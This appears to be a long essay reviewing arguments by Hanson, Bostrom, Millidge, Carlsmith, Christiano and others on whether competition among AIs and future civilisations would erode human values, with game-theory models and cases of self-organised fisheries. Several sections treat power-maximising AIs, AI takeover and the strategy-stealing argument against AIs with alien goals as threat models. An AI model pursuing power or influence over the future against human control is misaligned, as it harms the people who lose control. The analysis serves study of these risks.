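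Bostrom means this as a warning, but Hanson is fairly content with it. In a reply to Alexander, he says he is grateful to be alive and accepts that evolution will keep changing his descendants, including their values. His main evidence is that competition shaped all the lives so far, and he judges that on average they were worth living. These include animals with brains, which have existed for at least half a billion years, and about a hundred billion humans. He would consider gambling on a single all-powerful AI if every other future were nearly worthless, but he sees no good reason to think so.

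He also asks which values Alexander wants to preserve. Hardly anyone insists that our descendants share our taste in films, but almost everyone would want them to keep more than a wish to reproduce. Alexander must want something in between, and Hanson does not see why others should accept that choice. Suppose our descendants communicate by text, stop paying much attention to sound, and mostly lose interest in music, but still enjoy other arts. Hanson doesn't find this terrible, and certainly not bad enough to justify a desperate gamble.

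The example is persuasive because so much survives in it. But Hanson also predicts that, fairly soon on an evolutionary timescale, competition will produce descendants who value reproduction directly and in the abstract. Such beings would keep art or friendship only while it helped them reproduce. That would be a much greater loss than the loss of music, and his argument for tolerating modest changes does not cover it.

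The historical record is also less reassuring than he suggests. If a fish lays a thousand eggs and the population stays the same size, then on average about 998 of the young die before they can reproduce. Whether the average fish has a good life depends largely on whether those young can feel anything, which nobody knows. This problem might not arise with uploads, because nobody needs to make a thousand copies to get two workers. But the record covers only creatures whose pleasures and pains helped guide their behaviour, and that may not be true of future minds.

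### Too little selection

In his recent work on "cultural drift", Hanson worries that selection has become too weak. For most of history, people lived in many small cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to shrink, lose wars or copy more successful neighbours. Since then, peace, wealth and medicine have made bad customs less deadly, while trade and mass media have merged these cultures into a few. Customs also change faster, partly because activists set out to change them. Firms still compete, so technology and business methods keep improving. But a civilisation's deepest norms face hardly any competition when nearly everyone shares them.

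When there are fewer cultures and they differ less, the covariance term in the Price equation is smaller. A larger share of cultural change then comes from the other term, and nothing ensures that this change helps a culture survive.

Low fertility is his main example. A population stays steady if women average about 2.1 children. If they average 1.4, each generation is two thirds the size of the one before, and after five generations about 13% of the original number remain. He expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to replace the dominant culture if it doesn't change.

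This complicates the case for stopping competition, because a culture that dies out cannot protect what it valued. But a maladaptive change can still be good. Birth rates have fallen partly because women have more education and more control over their own lives, and most people who know this would not want to reverse those gains. The decline is a reason to find ways of having children that are compatible with them, not to go back to letting the fastest-reproducing groups determine which values prevail.

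### How much can values change?

Hanson also challenges people who fear the values of future AIs, and Carlsmith thinks this challenge raises a real difficulty. Yudkowsky argues that human value is "fragile", so removing a single part could ruin everything. For example, beings who never got bored might spend eternity repeating one perfect experience.

How much is lost when a good future lacks one ingredient depends on how the ingredients combine. Suppose there are ten, each scored from 0 to 1. Losing one entirely reduces the value of a perfect future from 1 to 0.9 if that value is the average of the scores, but to 0 if it is their product. The pessimists usually have something like the product in mind. They add that a very powerful AI would search through so many possibilities that even a small error in its goals would lead to a worthless outcome.

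If this is right, it applies to people too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a universe of repeated bliss, or with lives spent inside a machine that simulates perfect experiences. Yudkowsky considers both futures nearly worthless. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to remove suffering. They agree about most everyday cases, but the negative utilitarians' ideal world might be empty. Taken far enough, the reasoning implies that people can't trust even their future selves, who might read a book and come to care about slightly different things.

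Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than an AI that filled the universe with paperclips. If so, some differences in values must be tolerable, and the pessimists need to explain why those that competition produces are not. Hanson's challenge therefore weakens the claim that any change would be a catastrophe, but it gives no reason to expect the changes to be good.

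### Millidge on where values come from

Beren Millidge tries to supply that reason in a December 2025 talk, published the following month. He points out that competition produced the very values that pessimists want to protect from it. If fierce competition could produce creatures like us, an argument that it always destroys what we care about must contain a mistake.

He begins with the fear that one supreme competitor will replace all the others. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet there are a huge number of kinds. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for the rest, and each new species creates opportunities for others. Rivals of a very successful species also benefit from specialising in beating it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. A variant with a constant 1% advantage eventually takes over a population. But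 if the advantage shrinks as the variant spreads and becomes a disadvantage above half the population, the variant levels off at half.

This shows that competition can preserve variety, though a varied world could still be worthless, and plankton presumably value nothing. Millidge's argument about values starts from cooperation. A group can defeat individuals who fight alone, so selection favours whatever holds groups together. Friendship and affection lead members to help each other in bad times. Anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too powerful to need their consent. Play and curiosity are useful instead because they lead animals to discover things. Human societies then turned such drives into ideas they could teach, such as duty, charity and honour. Like Hanson, Millidge doubts that easy conditions do much good, because he thinks populations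 that face little competition mostly drift at random.

The payoff table for the two firms shows how repeated dealings can reward cooperation. Suppose that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ that the firms meet again, and that a firm whose partner drops its safety tests will drop its own from then on. A firm that always tests expects the left-hand side below, and a firm that stops expects the right-hand side:

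$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 4+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

This holds whenever $\delta$ is at least one third. With a smaller chance of meeting again, cheating pays.

Millidge says that values like ours evolve only under certain conditions, and he is unsure whether AIs would meet them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AIs might differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roughly equal power | Others can unite against a bully | One AI might become stronger than all the rest combined |
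| Dealings that benefit both sides | Cooperation has to pay | AIs with single, opposed goals would have little to trade |
| A need to prevent cheating | Many human values exist to discourage it | AIs that could read each other's thoughts might not need those values |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AIs might remember everything and never die |
| Good communication | Large groups need to reach agreements | AIs could send each other their internal states directly |
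| Limited computing power | A rule like "do not steal" saves working out every case | AIs might calculate exactly when stealing pays |

AIs might cooperate much better than people, according to several rows of the table. But Millidge recognises that what makes cooperation easy can also make human values unnecessary. For example, AIs wouldn't need a sense of honour if none of them could cheat.

AIs could also merge, which humans can't do. Millidge hopes that a growing "super-mind" would have to offer values that its new members could share, much as liberal societies grew by letting people with different beliefs work together. But a simple bargain might be enough. A super-mind that wants paperclips could absorb an AI that wants staples by agreeing to spend 1% of their joint resources on staples. Both might gain from the deal without either adopting better values.

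Millidge advises developers to align as many AIs as possible, so that a large majority has reason to unite against the few that turn out badly. The aligned AIs' values need not be identical, as long as they overlap in ways that are good for people. He also hopes brain implants will let humans take part in the AIs' society, because talking would be too slow for humans to keep up.

### Friends and trading partners

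Readers who discussed the talk online objected that Millidge's argument conflates the cooperation of a friend, who cares about you for your own sake, with that of a strategic partner, who helps you only while it is in their interest. The two can look the same from outside for years.

Millidge suggests that limits on computing power would stop AIs from calculating every advantage, so they would rely on general rules of kindness and honesty. But people easily drop habits that stop being useful. A child who relies on her parents for lifts stops asking when she learns to drive, and it takes only ordinary intelligence to notice that kind of change. Limited computing power might make a strategic partner slower to betray you, but it would not make the partner a friend. Friendship lasts because people value their friends as ends, so the argument needs a reason to think selection would produce that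 kind of value again.

Evolution might also have solved the same problems in other ways. A crab's leg and a mouse's leg both work for walking but have little else in common. The drives that hold a society of AIs together could differ from love and loyalty at least as much.

Companies make agreements and protect their reputations, but a world containing only companies would be as empty as Bostrom's uninhabited society. Even real friendship among AIs might not extend to humans. Humans have long cooperated with one another, but this has done little for most of the other animals they live alongside, which, like the ravens in Hendrycks's example, have little to offer in return.

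Millidge accepted much of this in the discussion. He said that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but does not always do so, and that future cooperation might not include humans or match what we call good. This weaker claim is well supported. It refutes the view that competition must destroy all value, but leaves open how much value would survive.

### Which goods would survive?

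Carlsmith asks how closely each good is tied to power. He imagines a world dominated by power-maximising values, which treat growth and control of resources as ends in themselves. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit intelligent rivals, so they would not be mindless and would probably keep learning. If strategies kept changing in response to one another, the world might also be as varied as a rainforest. But when two things usually go together, selecting very strongly for only one of them tends to separate them. Goods that are merely correlated with power are therefore in danger, unlike those that power requires, which are fairly safe.

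Consciousness may survive competition. If any mind that models itself and the world is conscious to some degree, competition that favours intelligence would produce a great deal of consciousness. But if consciousness is peculiar to brains, or to minds organised as single wholes, competition could remove it, as in Bostrom's scenario of the outsourcers. No one understands consciousness well enough to say which view is right.

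It is harder to argue that pleasure would survive competition. Intelligent agents would still have preferences, and satisfying a preference might always feel good. But selection favors whatever motivates agents most effectively, and fear of failure might motivate them as effectively as enjoyment does. Even if every competitor were conscious, competition would not ensure that their lives were more pleasant than painful.

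**Beauty** might survive if it were simply the look of things that work well, as some people say of a gazelle. Carlsmith doubts this, since missiles and factories also work well and are not especially beautiful. Art might survive instead as a display that uses up resources to prove its maker's quality, but Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on this. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and beings that copy themselves do not need mates. Second, better ways of proving one's quality may replace display. A bank judges a customer's wealth by financial records, not by the customer's watch, and future minds could hire auditors to inspect them directly. Third, although some displays may be as beautiful as a nightingale's song, many are worthless in themselves. Bostrom mentions the toad's croak, and rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl people of the Pacific Northwest publicly destroyed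 great quantities of their own wealth at potlatch ceremonies.

Concern for the weak is the value least likely to survive competition, because the weak can do little in return. Kindness to them can still signal to others that a person would make a trustworthy friend, but an auditor who could read minds would make that signal unnecessary too. Concern for the weak would then last only among agents who valued it for its own sake and could withstand the disadvantage it brought them. Humans who could no longer compete with machines would depend on such agents.

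## Shulman, Christiano and Carlsmith: can good values hold their own?

The pessimists' fourth premise is that restraint makes agents less competitive. If so, agents who care about the weak will gradually lose their power. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano reply that good values require very little restraint while the competition lasts. An agent can gather resources just as its rivals do and later spend them on what it cares about.

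### Compete now, enjoy it later

Suppose two parties start with equal wealth, and each could grow by 5% a year. One reinvests everything. The other gives up half a percentage point of growth to pay for art, leisure and looking after the old. After $t$ years its share of their combined wealth is

$$s(t)=\frac{1.045^t}{1.045^t+1.05^t}$$

| Years | Share if it spends as it goes | Share if it postpones the spending |
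| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 44% | 50% |
| 200 | 28% | 50% |
| 500 | 8% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 50% |

The party that spends as it goes gets richer every year, but its share of total wealth still becomes negligible. If it postpones its spending, it keeps half of the total, and in year 1,000 it owns about 118 times as much as it would have otherwise.

But if the competition never ends, postponing spending doesn't solve the problem, because the party's share starts to fall as soon as it begins to spend. The reply works only if there is a point after which slower growth no longer matters. Shulman, writing in 2012, proposes one based on cosmology. He imagines two civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time. One wants to fill the universe with people leading rich and happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. Both send out self-replicating probes, which have to carry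 an artificial intelligence, star maps and a huge library of technology. An instruction to create worthwhile lives later might add a billionth to the data. Since most of a probe is fuel and machinery, he suggests that the instruction might slow it by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, the probe with the instruction would be a hundredth of a light-year behind and would arrive about four days late.

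These figures are guesses, but even if the handicap were a million times larger, the probe would be only 10,000 years late. Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within some billions of light-years are within reach, so selection has a limited time to work. If the supply of unclaimed galaxies were endless, any handicap would eventually be fatal, because the faster civilisation would get far enough ahead to surround the slower one.

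Hanson agreed in a comment, provided that the patient civilisation starts with a large part of the frontier and first competes as aggressively as everyone else. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

### Selection for patience

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues more generally that an agent wanting to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons to survive, acquire resources and defend itself as one wanting to fill it with copies of itself. So among agents that plan far ahead, he sees no reason for selection to favour selfish ones.

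He thinks animals are a special case, although they seem to be evidence against this. An animal doesn't work backwards from a distant goal, so it gathers food and reproduces only if it has drives to do so. Humans plan a little better, but they can't choose what their children will value. Machines could plan better still and choose what their successors value.

Christiano thinks selection under those conditions favours patience. Suppose two equally rich investors both earn 5% a year, but one consumes 3% of her wealth each year and the other 1%. After a century the second is nearly eight times as rich as the first. People who care about the distant future may also have more children, or use their political influence to shape institutions rather than to win today's disputes. Christiano concludes that the people today who care what happens in a thousand years will have the most influence then.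 He thinks people's wishes for the distant future are mostly altruistic, so he expects the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

The argument about patience is good, but patient people are not necessarily kind, since someone who wants an eternal empire is also prepared to wait. *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that even if people with good values gain more than their share of influence, it is unclear whether they would succeed in making the future go well.

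The programmer Wei Dai raised a different objection, that someone would have to build agents with stable, altruistic values before much more evolution took place, and that such agents might be too inefficient to survive against other designs. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won early by doing something irreversible such as killing everyone else. He conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and put the chance that people would handle this well at more than 50% but less than 90%.

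### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano (2019) named the underlying idea and stated it more exactly in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with alien goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that wins them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can use for whatever they later decide they want.

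The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win. If there were one, the first player could steal it by making any opening move and then playing as if they were second, since an extra move never hurts.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* applies the idea to a world in which such an AI controls 1% of all resources and humans control 99%. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, it divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can acquire influence as effectively as the AI does, all one hundred parties are in the same position, so each should expect 1% of the influence over the future, and humans together should expect 99%.

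In his post, Christiano assumed this for the sake of argument and discussed many ways it could fail. One is that people also care about the present. If humans devote only a tenth of their 99% to the long run and the AI devotes everything, the AI's share of long-run resources rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the dynamics afterwards. Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. He also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that people would have their own AIs, which would know as much as the rival AI about which resources are worth having.

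Taylor's symmetry argument also requires that whatever one side loses, the other gains. Wei Dai later described a game in which this doesn't hold. Player A gets 3 points for winning, 2 if B wins, and 0 if both are ruined. Player B gets 3 for winning and 0 otherwise. A moves first and can gamble, pass or surrender. Whoever gambles has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If A passes, B has the same options, and if B also passes, each has an even chance of winning.

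B would gamble if it got the chance, because a 60% chance of 3 points is worth 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. A can therefore expect 1.2 points from passing (a 60% chance of 2), 1.8 from gambling, and 2 from surrendering. So A surrenders, and B wins without risk. Both have the same moves, but A loses because it would rather see B win than see everyone ruined, which lets B profit from a threat that A could not use against B. An agent that cares about the whole world is likely to be in A's position often.

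### When goodness is a handicap

In a talk in July 2025, Carlsmith tried to identify the really hard part of this problem. He grants that human labour will not be competitive once machines can do everything better, but he distinguishes the labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children don't need to be good at fighting. Similarly, highly competitive AIs could earn money and defend territory for people who do neither. But even if engineers knew how to make AIs serve human values faithfully, those values might put the AIs at a disadvantage.

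Carlsmith then separates two problems that he thinks Alexander conflates in his essay on Moloch: the multipolar trap and the possibility that good values are themselves a handicap.

A small model from Wei Dai shows the difference. Two civilisations, A and B, each own half of one galaxy and race for a second. Each burns part of what it owns, $c_A$ or $c_B$, and its share of the new galaxy equals its share of everything burned. A ends up with

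$$U_A = 0.5 - c_A + \frac{c_A}{c_A+c_B}$$

If both want to keep as much as possible, each burns 0.25 of a galaxy, half of what it had, and finishes with 0.75. If they agreed to divide the new galaxy without a race, each could finish with 1. Both would gain from agreeing, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, especially if technology makes promises easier to verify.

Suppose instead that B has power-maximising values. B has no use for its half-galaxy except to grow, so it burns the whole half. A's best response is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins A 29% of the new galaxy and leaves it with 0.59 of a galaxy in total. B takes the other 71% and will burn that as well.

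A can't solve this by bargaining. Two firms that both value safety testing can agree to keep it, because each prefers that to neither testing. But B doesn't see the burning as a loss, so it gains nothing from an agreement to burn less. The same is true of weapons, if B enjoys building them. A could offer B something in return, but only resources, which B would use to grow. At best, A could concede 71% of the new galaxy in advance and save its own fuel, provided it trusted B to respect the border afterwards.

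Carlsmith admits that he defeats the assumption easily by choosing the worst opponent from all possible value systems. A rival that wanted to make paperclips, by contrast, would have plenty to bargain about. How serious the problem is therefore depends on whether power-maximising values are likely to arise. Carlsmith thinks there is some pressure towards them, since an agent that comes to love a useful thing for its own sake may pursue it more effectively. Similarly, Christiano observed that human organisations that value expansion itself expand readily, while others struggle to expand without compromising what they stand for.

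Carlsmith's other cases are less extreme but in one respect harder to answer. Most of the handicaps below affect how an agent behaves during the race, so the agent can't postpone them until the race is over, as it can with art and leisure.

Moral constraints are the most familiar example. An agent that refuses to lie or steal has to refuse now, while its rival does both. The most competitive strategy might also involve suffering or tyranny, so copying it would destroy some of what the agent wanted to protect. Free societies have done well against dictatorships, but Carlsmith points out that this evidence covers roughly a century and a small share of possible political systems. But honest agents find partners more easily, and many rivals will have scruples too.

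The cost of keeping humans alive soon stops mattering as the economy grows. If it is 1% of output today, it will be 0.01% once the economy is a hundred times larger. Human fragility matters more, because an agent that has to protect humans from an engineered plague might need to keep them in sealed shelters, while a rival made of machines wouldn't be threatened by the plague at all.

Indifference to value drift could be a larger advantage. Suppose each redesign of an AI makes it 10% more capable. A reckless developer releases a new version every year. A careful one takes 10% longer to check that each version still has the old values. After 200 years the reckless line has gone through 200 redesigns and the careful one about 182, which makes the reckless line nearly six times as capable. The careful developer can't put off the checks, because it might later no longer want to make them.

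Agents that don't stop to reflect have a similar advantage. They may adopt a strategy that is wrong by their own standards because they never ask whether it is. In the growth example, if a party stopped growing for ten years to think, its share would fall from 50% to 38%. It would then stay at 38%, so a single long pause does much less damage than a small permanent disadvantage.

### Burning the cosmic commons

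The idea of a race that consumes the prize comes from Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. His colonists send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars. A seed that arrives safely grows into a colony, and the colony builds more seeds. In simplified form, the number of new colonies that each colony founds, when there are still plenty of free oases, is

$$G=\frac{R}{C\,A}$$

where $R$ is what the colony has to spend when it launches, $C$ is the cost of one seed, and $A$ is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. Waiting longer raises $R$. Flying faster or further raises $C$ or $A$.

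Suppose a colony could wait, launch 1,000 slow seeds, lose 99% of them and found ten colonies. Or it could leave early with 200 fast seeds, lose all but one and found a single colony further out. Colonies that wait multiply tenfold each generation, but as long as $G$ is above 1, some colonists can give up part of this growth for speed and pull ahead without dying out. The colonists at the very front are therefore those who travel as fast as they can while just replacing themselves, which means that on average only one of the seeds each colony launches survives.

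Colonists behind the front who have kept their ancestors' values hurry to catch up instead of settling down to build a lasting civilisation. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

The result depends on several assumptions. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands first gets them. Colonies differ in their values and act independently. The wave has travelled far enough for selection to determine how the front behaves. Hanson says these are not the only reasonable assumptions. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

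Shulman's point about a finite universe counts against the third assumption. He adds that burning resources for speed makes less sense as the unclaimed galaxies run out, so a eudaemonic civilisation would stop doing it well before the end. The racing colonists would also leave the trunks untouched. These are resources that can't support rapid growth, such as slow-burning starlight, but they might support a great many happy lives. Hanson notes that a slower wave of colonists with different values could follow the first and use what it left. So the model does not show that a race would destroy everything worth having.

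Physics also limits what a colonist can gain by using more energy to travel faster. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% of the speed of light takes more than three times as much energy but shortens a journey of a billion light-years by less than 0.1%. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suspects that even a race without any agreement would consume only a small fraction of the available resources. Wei Dai replies that a civilisation could use its surplus to build more ships, including warships, instead of travelling faster. Both have said they are unsure about parts of the question.

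### If holding is easier than taking

Hanson's model leaves out differences in how hard an oasis is to defend, and the patient strategy depends heavily on that difficulty. If defence were much easier than attack, a civilisation could claim its galaxies, put a small part of its wealth into defences and spend the rest on whatever it liked. A power-maximising neighbour could grow faster only into unclaimed territory. Without that advantage, the eudaemonic civilisation would have to keep matching its neighbour's weapons for ever and would never get to enjoy its wealth.

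Defensive advantage would, if anything, raise the stakes of the race for unclaimed space, because whoever arrived first would keep what they took. Civilisations that wanted to think before they launched would lose out permanently.

Distance is the main reason to expect an advantage for defenders. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg points out that a missile fired at someone on Mars takes months to arrive, which gives the target time to move away. By contrast, an article in Nautilus argues that colonising the universe could raise the chance of human annihilation. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to that line of argument, calls its Hobbesian picture largely flawed.

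In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, Greenblatt says he thinks defence is about 80% likely to have the advantage in most respects, because things in space are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources. An attacker would need far more resources than a defender who got there first. He therefore estimates that doing nothing about power-maximising rivals would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

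This calculation treats the loss as total if attackers have the advantage and close to zero if defenders do. The assumption about defenders looks too optimistic, since rivals could still win the race for some of the unclaimed galaxies. If they took a tenth of the value in that case, the expected loss would be 28%. The assumption about attackers may be too pessimistic, because even a world of power-maximisers might contain something of value. Greenblatt also says that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack, so defending them would take a lot of resources. He gives roughly a 40% chance that a civilisation could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and that no border could stop.

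The estimate is rough, but it is far from Kaczynski's near certainty. An expected loss of a fifth is enormous, but it still leaves most of the value in place. Greenblatt agrees that serious precautions would be necessary if attackers had the advantage. Carlsmith is less confident about defence, and concludes that the best futures probably depend on stopping power-maximising agents from arising or growing strong, despite the dangers of the central control this might require.

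### The long wait

Anyone who postpones everything they value must keep valuing it while they wait. Christiano gives the example of a charitable foundation that can expand only by hiring, and whose new staff slowly pull its aims back towards those of people in general. Machines could copy their goals far more accurately, but Shulman's civilisation might have to wait for billions of years. If one colony in a billion lost its original aims each year, and nobody corrected the losses, only about one in 22,000 would still have them after ten billion years. Colonies far behind the frontier could stop waiting much sooner, because their actions would no longer affect the race. But accurate copying would not help if a colony came to like growth through putting it first for a thousand years.

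The wealth has to stay safe for just as long. In the growth example, if there is a 0.5% chance each year that somebody seizes everything the patient party has saved, its chance of still owning anything after 1,000 years is about 0.7%. That is roughly as bad as the 0.8% share it would have had by spending half a point of growth every year. A party facing that risk would do better to spend as it goes, because it would at least have had the art and the leisure.

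## Coordination without a world government

A patient civilisation can keep its savings if its rivals cannot take them, or if it can rely on their promises not to. Neither condition obviously requires a world government. Independent powers could make the same kind of agreement as the two firms in the payoff table, provided they can maintain it themselves.

### Three ways out, and what follows if all of them fail

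Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or strong defensive advantage could prevent an evolutionary future. Defensive advantage may already have protected an uncompetitive way of life on the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers probably faced no competition from farmers until ships could reach them.

If all three conditions are absent, Assadi finds it difficult to see how anyone could escape. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least the probability that all three are absent:

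$$P(E)\;\ge\;P(\text{no }W)\times P(\text{no }C\mid\text{no }W)\times P(\text{no }D\mid\text{no }W,\text{ no }C)$$

$E$ is an evolutionary future, $W$ a world government, $C$ strong coordination and $D$ strong defensive advantage. The vertical bar means "given that". Assadi recommends no particular numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Someone might think it 70% likely that no world government will arise, 60% likely that the powers will fail to coordinate strongly without one, and 50% likely that defence will have no strong advantage if there is neither. Since 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, that person should consider an evolutionary future at least 21% likely.

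The formula is most difficult to accept for people who want to dismiss the danger. To get the minimum below 1%, they must be almost certain that one of the conditions will hold, or fairly confident that all three will. If the three probabilities in the formula are equal, each must be below about 22%.

The 21% figure is a minimum because a world government could exist and still let competition continue. But it assumes there is no fourth way out. If good values barely reduce competitiveness, as Christiano hopes, competition might never lead to a future people would reject, and 21% could be too high. The formula also assumes that humanity survives and stays in control. A 10% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first would reduce 21% to about 19%.

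The last number is also easy to get wrong, because defence and coordination are probably linked. When defence is easy, a broken promise does less damage, so powers can risk trusting one another more. Attack is therefore more likely to be easy in a world where coordination has failed than in the average world. Raising the last number from 0.5 to 0.7 to reflect this gives 29%.

### Why selfish powers might keep a bargain

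Repeated dealings can keep selfish firms honest, and the same reasoning applies to powers with more to gain by cheating. Take two powers that each get 3 a year while both keep an agreement and 1 a year while both break it. A power that breaks it alone gets 5 that year, but the other side then stops cooperating for good. Let $\delta$ be how much next year counts compared with this year. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when

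$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $3\ge 5-4\delta$, so next year has to count at least half as much as this one. The two firms needed only a third because cheating gave them 4 instead of 5.

Two powers can cooperate even if neither is kind and no third party makes them. This is the best reason to think that many powers could cooperate without a ruler. It doesn't guarantee that they will, since two powers that each expect the other to cheat have no reason to start cooperating.

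Secret cheating makes the agreement harder to keep, and so does the possibility of a decisive win. Let $d$ be the chance that the other side notices a violation in any given year. Until it notices, the cheat keeps collecting 5. Let $w$ be the chance that a year of cheating lets the cheat win outright, after which it gets 5 every year for ever. The condition then becomes

$$\delta\,(1+d)\,(1-w)\;\ge\;1$$

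| Chance of noticing per year | How much next year must count if nobody can win outright | Largest yearly chance of an outright win the agreement can survive if next year counts 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50% | 44% |
| 50% | 67% | 26% |
| 25% | 80% | 11% |
| 10% | 91% | None |

In the middle column, inspectors who miss three violations out of four each year can still deter patient powers from cheating. In the last column, no amount of patience or inspection is enough once a year of cheating has an even chance of winning everything, because the loser may never get a chance to punish the winner.

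### Fishers who made their own rules

The calculation also assumes that nobody new joins the game. Real communities have had to deal with newcomers and much else that the formula leaves out. According to Assadi, the ecologist Garrett Hardin assumed that only the state could save a shared resource, either by managing it or by dividing it into private property and enforcing the owners' rights. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Ostrom (1990) describes users who solved the problem themselves.

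In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers in Alanya, on the south coast of Turkey, were fighting over the best places to set their nets, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than a decade working out a better system. Every September the fishers draw lots for named sites, spaced so that no net blocks another. Each day until January everyone moves one site to the east, and after that one site to the west, so that all have an equal chance at the migrating fish.

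The system takes very little effort to police. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there early, so he catches anyone who tries to take it. The others support him because they want the same protection when they have a good site. Ostrom reports that the fishers easily settled the few violations in the local coffeehouse.

Kaivanto (2018) uses game theory to show that lotteries of this kind are fair and raise the total expected value of a fishery. A small example shows why people obey them. Two fishers choose between a good site, worth 4 to a fisher who has it alone, and a poor one worth 2. If both go to the good site, they get in each other's way and earn 1 each. If both go to the poor site, they earn nothing. When a coin toss decides who goes where, each earns 3 on average, and the one sent to the poor site would cut his earnings from 2 to 1 if he disobeyed. Without the coin or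 any other signal, the stable pattern is for each to choose the good site 80% of the time, and each earns 1.6 on average.

Obeying the coin is worthwhile even if the two never meet again, but in the firms' trap each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. So Alanya is good evidence that people can organise themselves, but weaker evidence that rivals will hold back when doing so is a real sacrifice.

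Assadi says the Alanya fishers also agreed to limit the number of licences. But in Ostrom's account, every licensed fisher could take part, and national law put no limit on licences. The lottery assigned the fishing sites, and it could still work with slightly more boats than sites. According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, there were 37 boats for 34 sites in 1983, so some fishers drew no site and waited to rotate in. The agreement had little legal force, and researchers have found no record of what happened to it later.

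Two other Turkish fisheries failed to organise. At Bodrum, about 400 fishers worked the same waters with very different equipment. The government had encouraged some of them to build trawlers and rarely enforced the rule that kept trawlers away from the shore. A cooperative tried to settle the conflicts but had disappeared by 1983. The Bay of Izmir had 1,800 fishers, and several cooperatives represented groups in conflict with one another. Ostrom attributes both failures partly to the size of the groups and their conflicting interests, and partly to the fishers having nowhere they could easily make enforceable agreements.

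Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, had a good system for sharing its beach but lost most of the benefit to newcomers. The beach had room for only two large nets at a time, so the fishers took turns in an elaborate order that gave each net a chance at the best times and places. A researcher who spent two years there never saw a dispute about the order. But people kept adding nets. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets one share brought in 1/160 of the year's catch. Two brothers who inherited a single share would get 1/320 each. If one kept the share and the other helped build a new net, each would get 1/168, and everyone else would get slightly less. The best number of nets for the village was 20 to 30, but it had 71 by 1945 and 108 by 1966.

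Most of the fishers wanted a limit, and the government had set one, but an entrepreneur evaded it with help from his member of parliament. When the fishers skipped the new nets in the rotation, a brawl broke out at sea, and armed police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turn. The fishers understood the problem, Ostrom stresses, but they lacked the authority to make and enforce their own rule. Sovereign states have no higher authority that could overrule an agreement like this or keep newcomers out.

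Ostrom suggests several reasons why some groups stay trapped. Their members may have no way to communicate or build trust, or may not expect to share a future. Powerful members may benefit from the way things are, or outside changes may come too fast for the group to adjust. The leading AI powers are few and can easily talk to one another, which helps, but the speed of change works against them.

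### Why rivals fight when both could do better

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why states ever fight when war is costly and they could agree on a similar outcome in advance. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100. The stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war that would cost each side 10. Fighting is therefore worth 50 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker. If they divide the land so that the stronger gets more than 50 but less than 70, both do better than they would by fighting.

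Fearon finds two main obstacles to such bargains. One is private information. Suppose the stronger state has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 85%. It will accept no less than 75, but its rival still believes the old odds and will offer no more than 70. The stronger state could show its rival the weapon, but the rival could then prepare for it. It could simply claim to have one, but a state without such a weapon would make the same claim to get a better deal.

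The other obstacle is that states can't bind themselves to an agreement. Suppose the two agree to divide the land 60 to 40, and the extra territory raises the stronger state's chance of winning a later war to 80%. The stronger state can then demand more, and the weaker one could end up with as little as 10, which is all it would expect from fighting at those odds. Fighting today is worth 30 to the weaker state, so it may reject a fair offer that it doubts will last.

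Fearon considers a third possibility, that some things cannot be divided, such as the throne of Spain. He finds this less convincing, because the side that gives way can receive something else in return, and rivals can also take turns or draw lots. He makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting, as power-maximising agents might.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, uses Fearon's two obstacles to analyze a race between states to build superintelligence. It concludes that both, especially the inability to commit, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The first state to succeed might be strong enough to ignore every promise it had made. A rival that expected this would have reason to attack while it still could.

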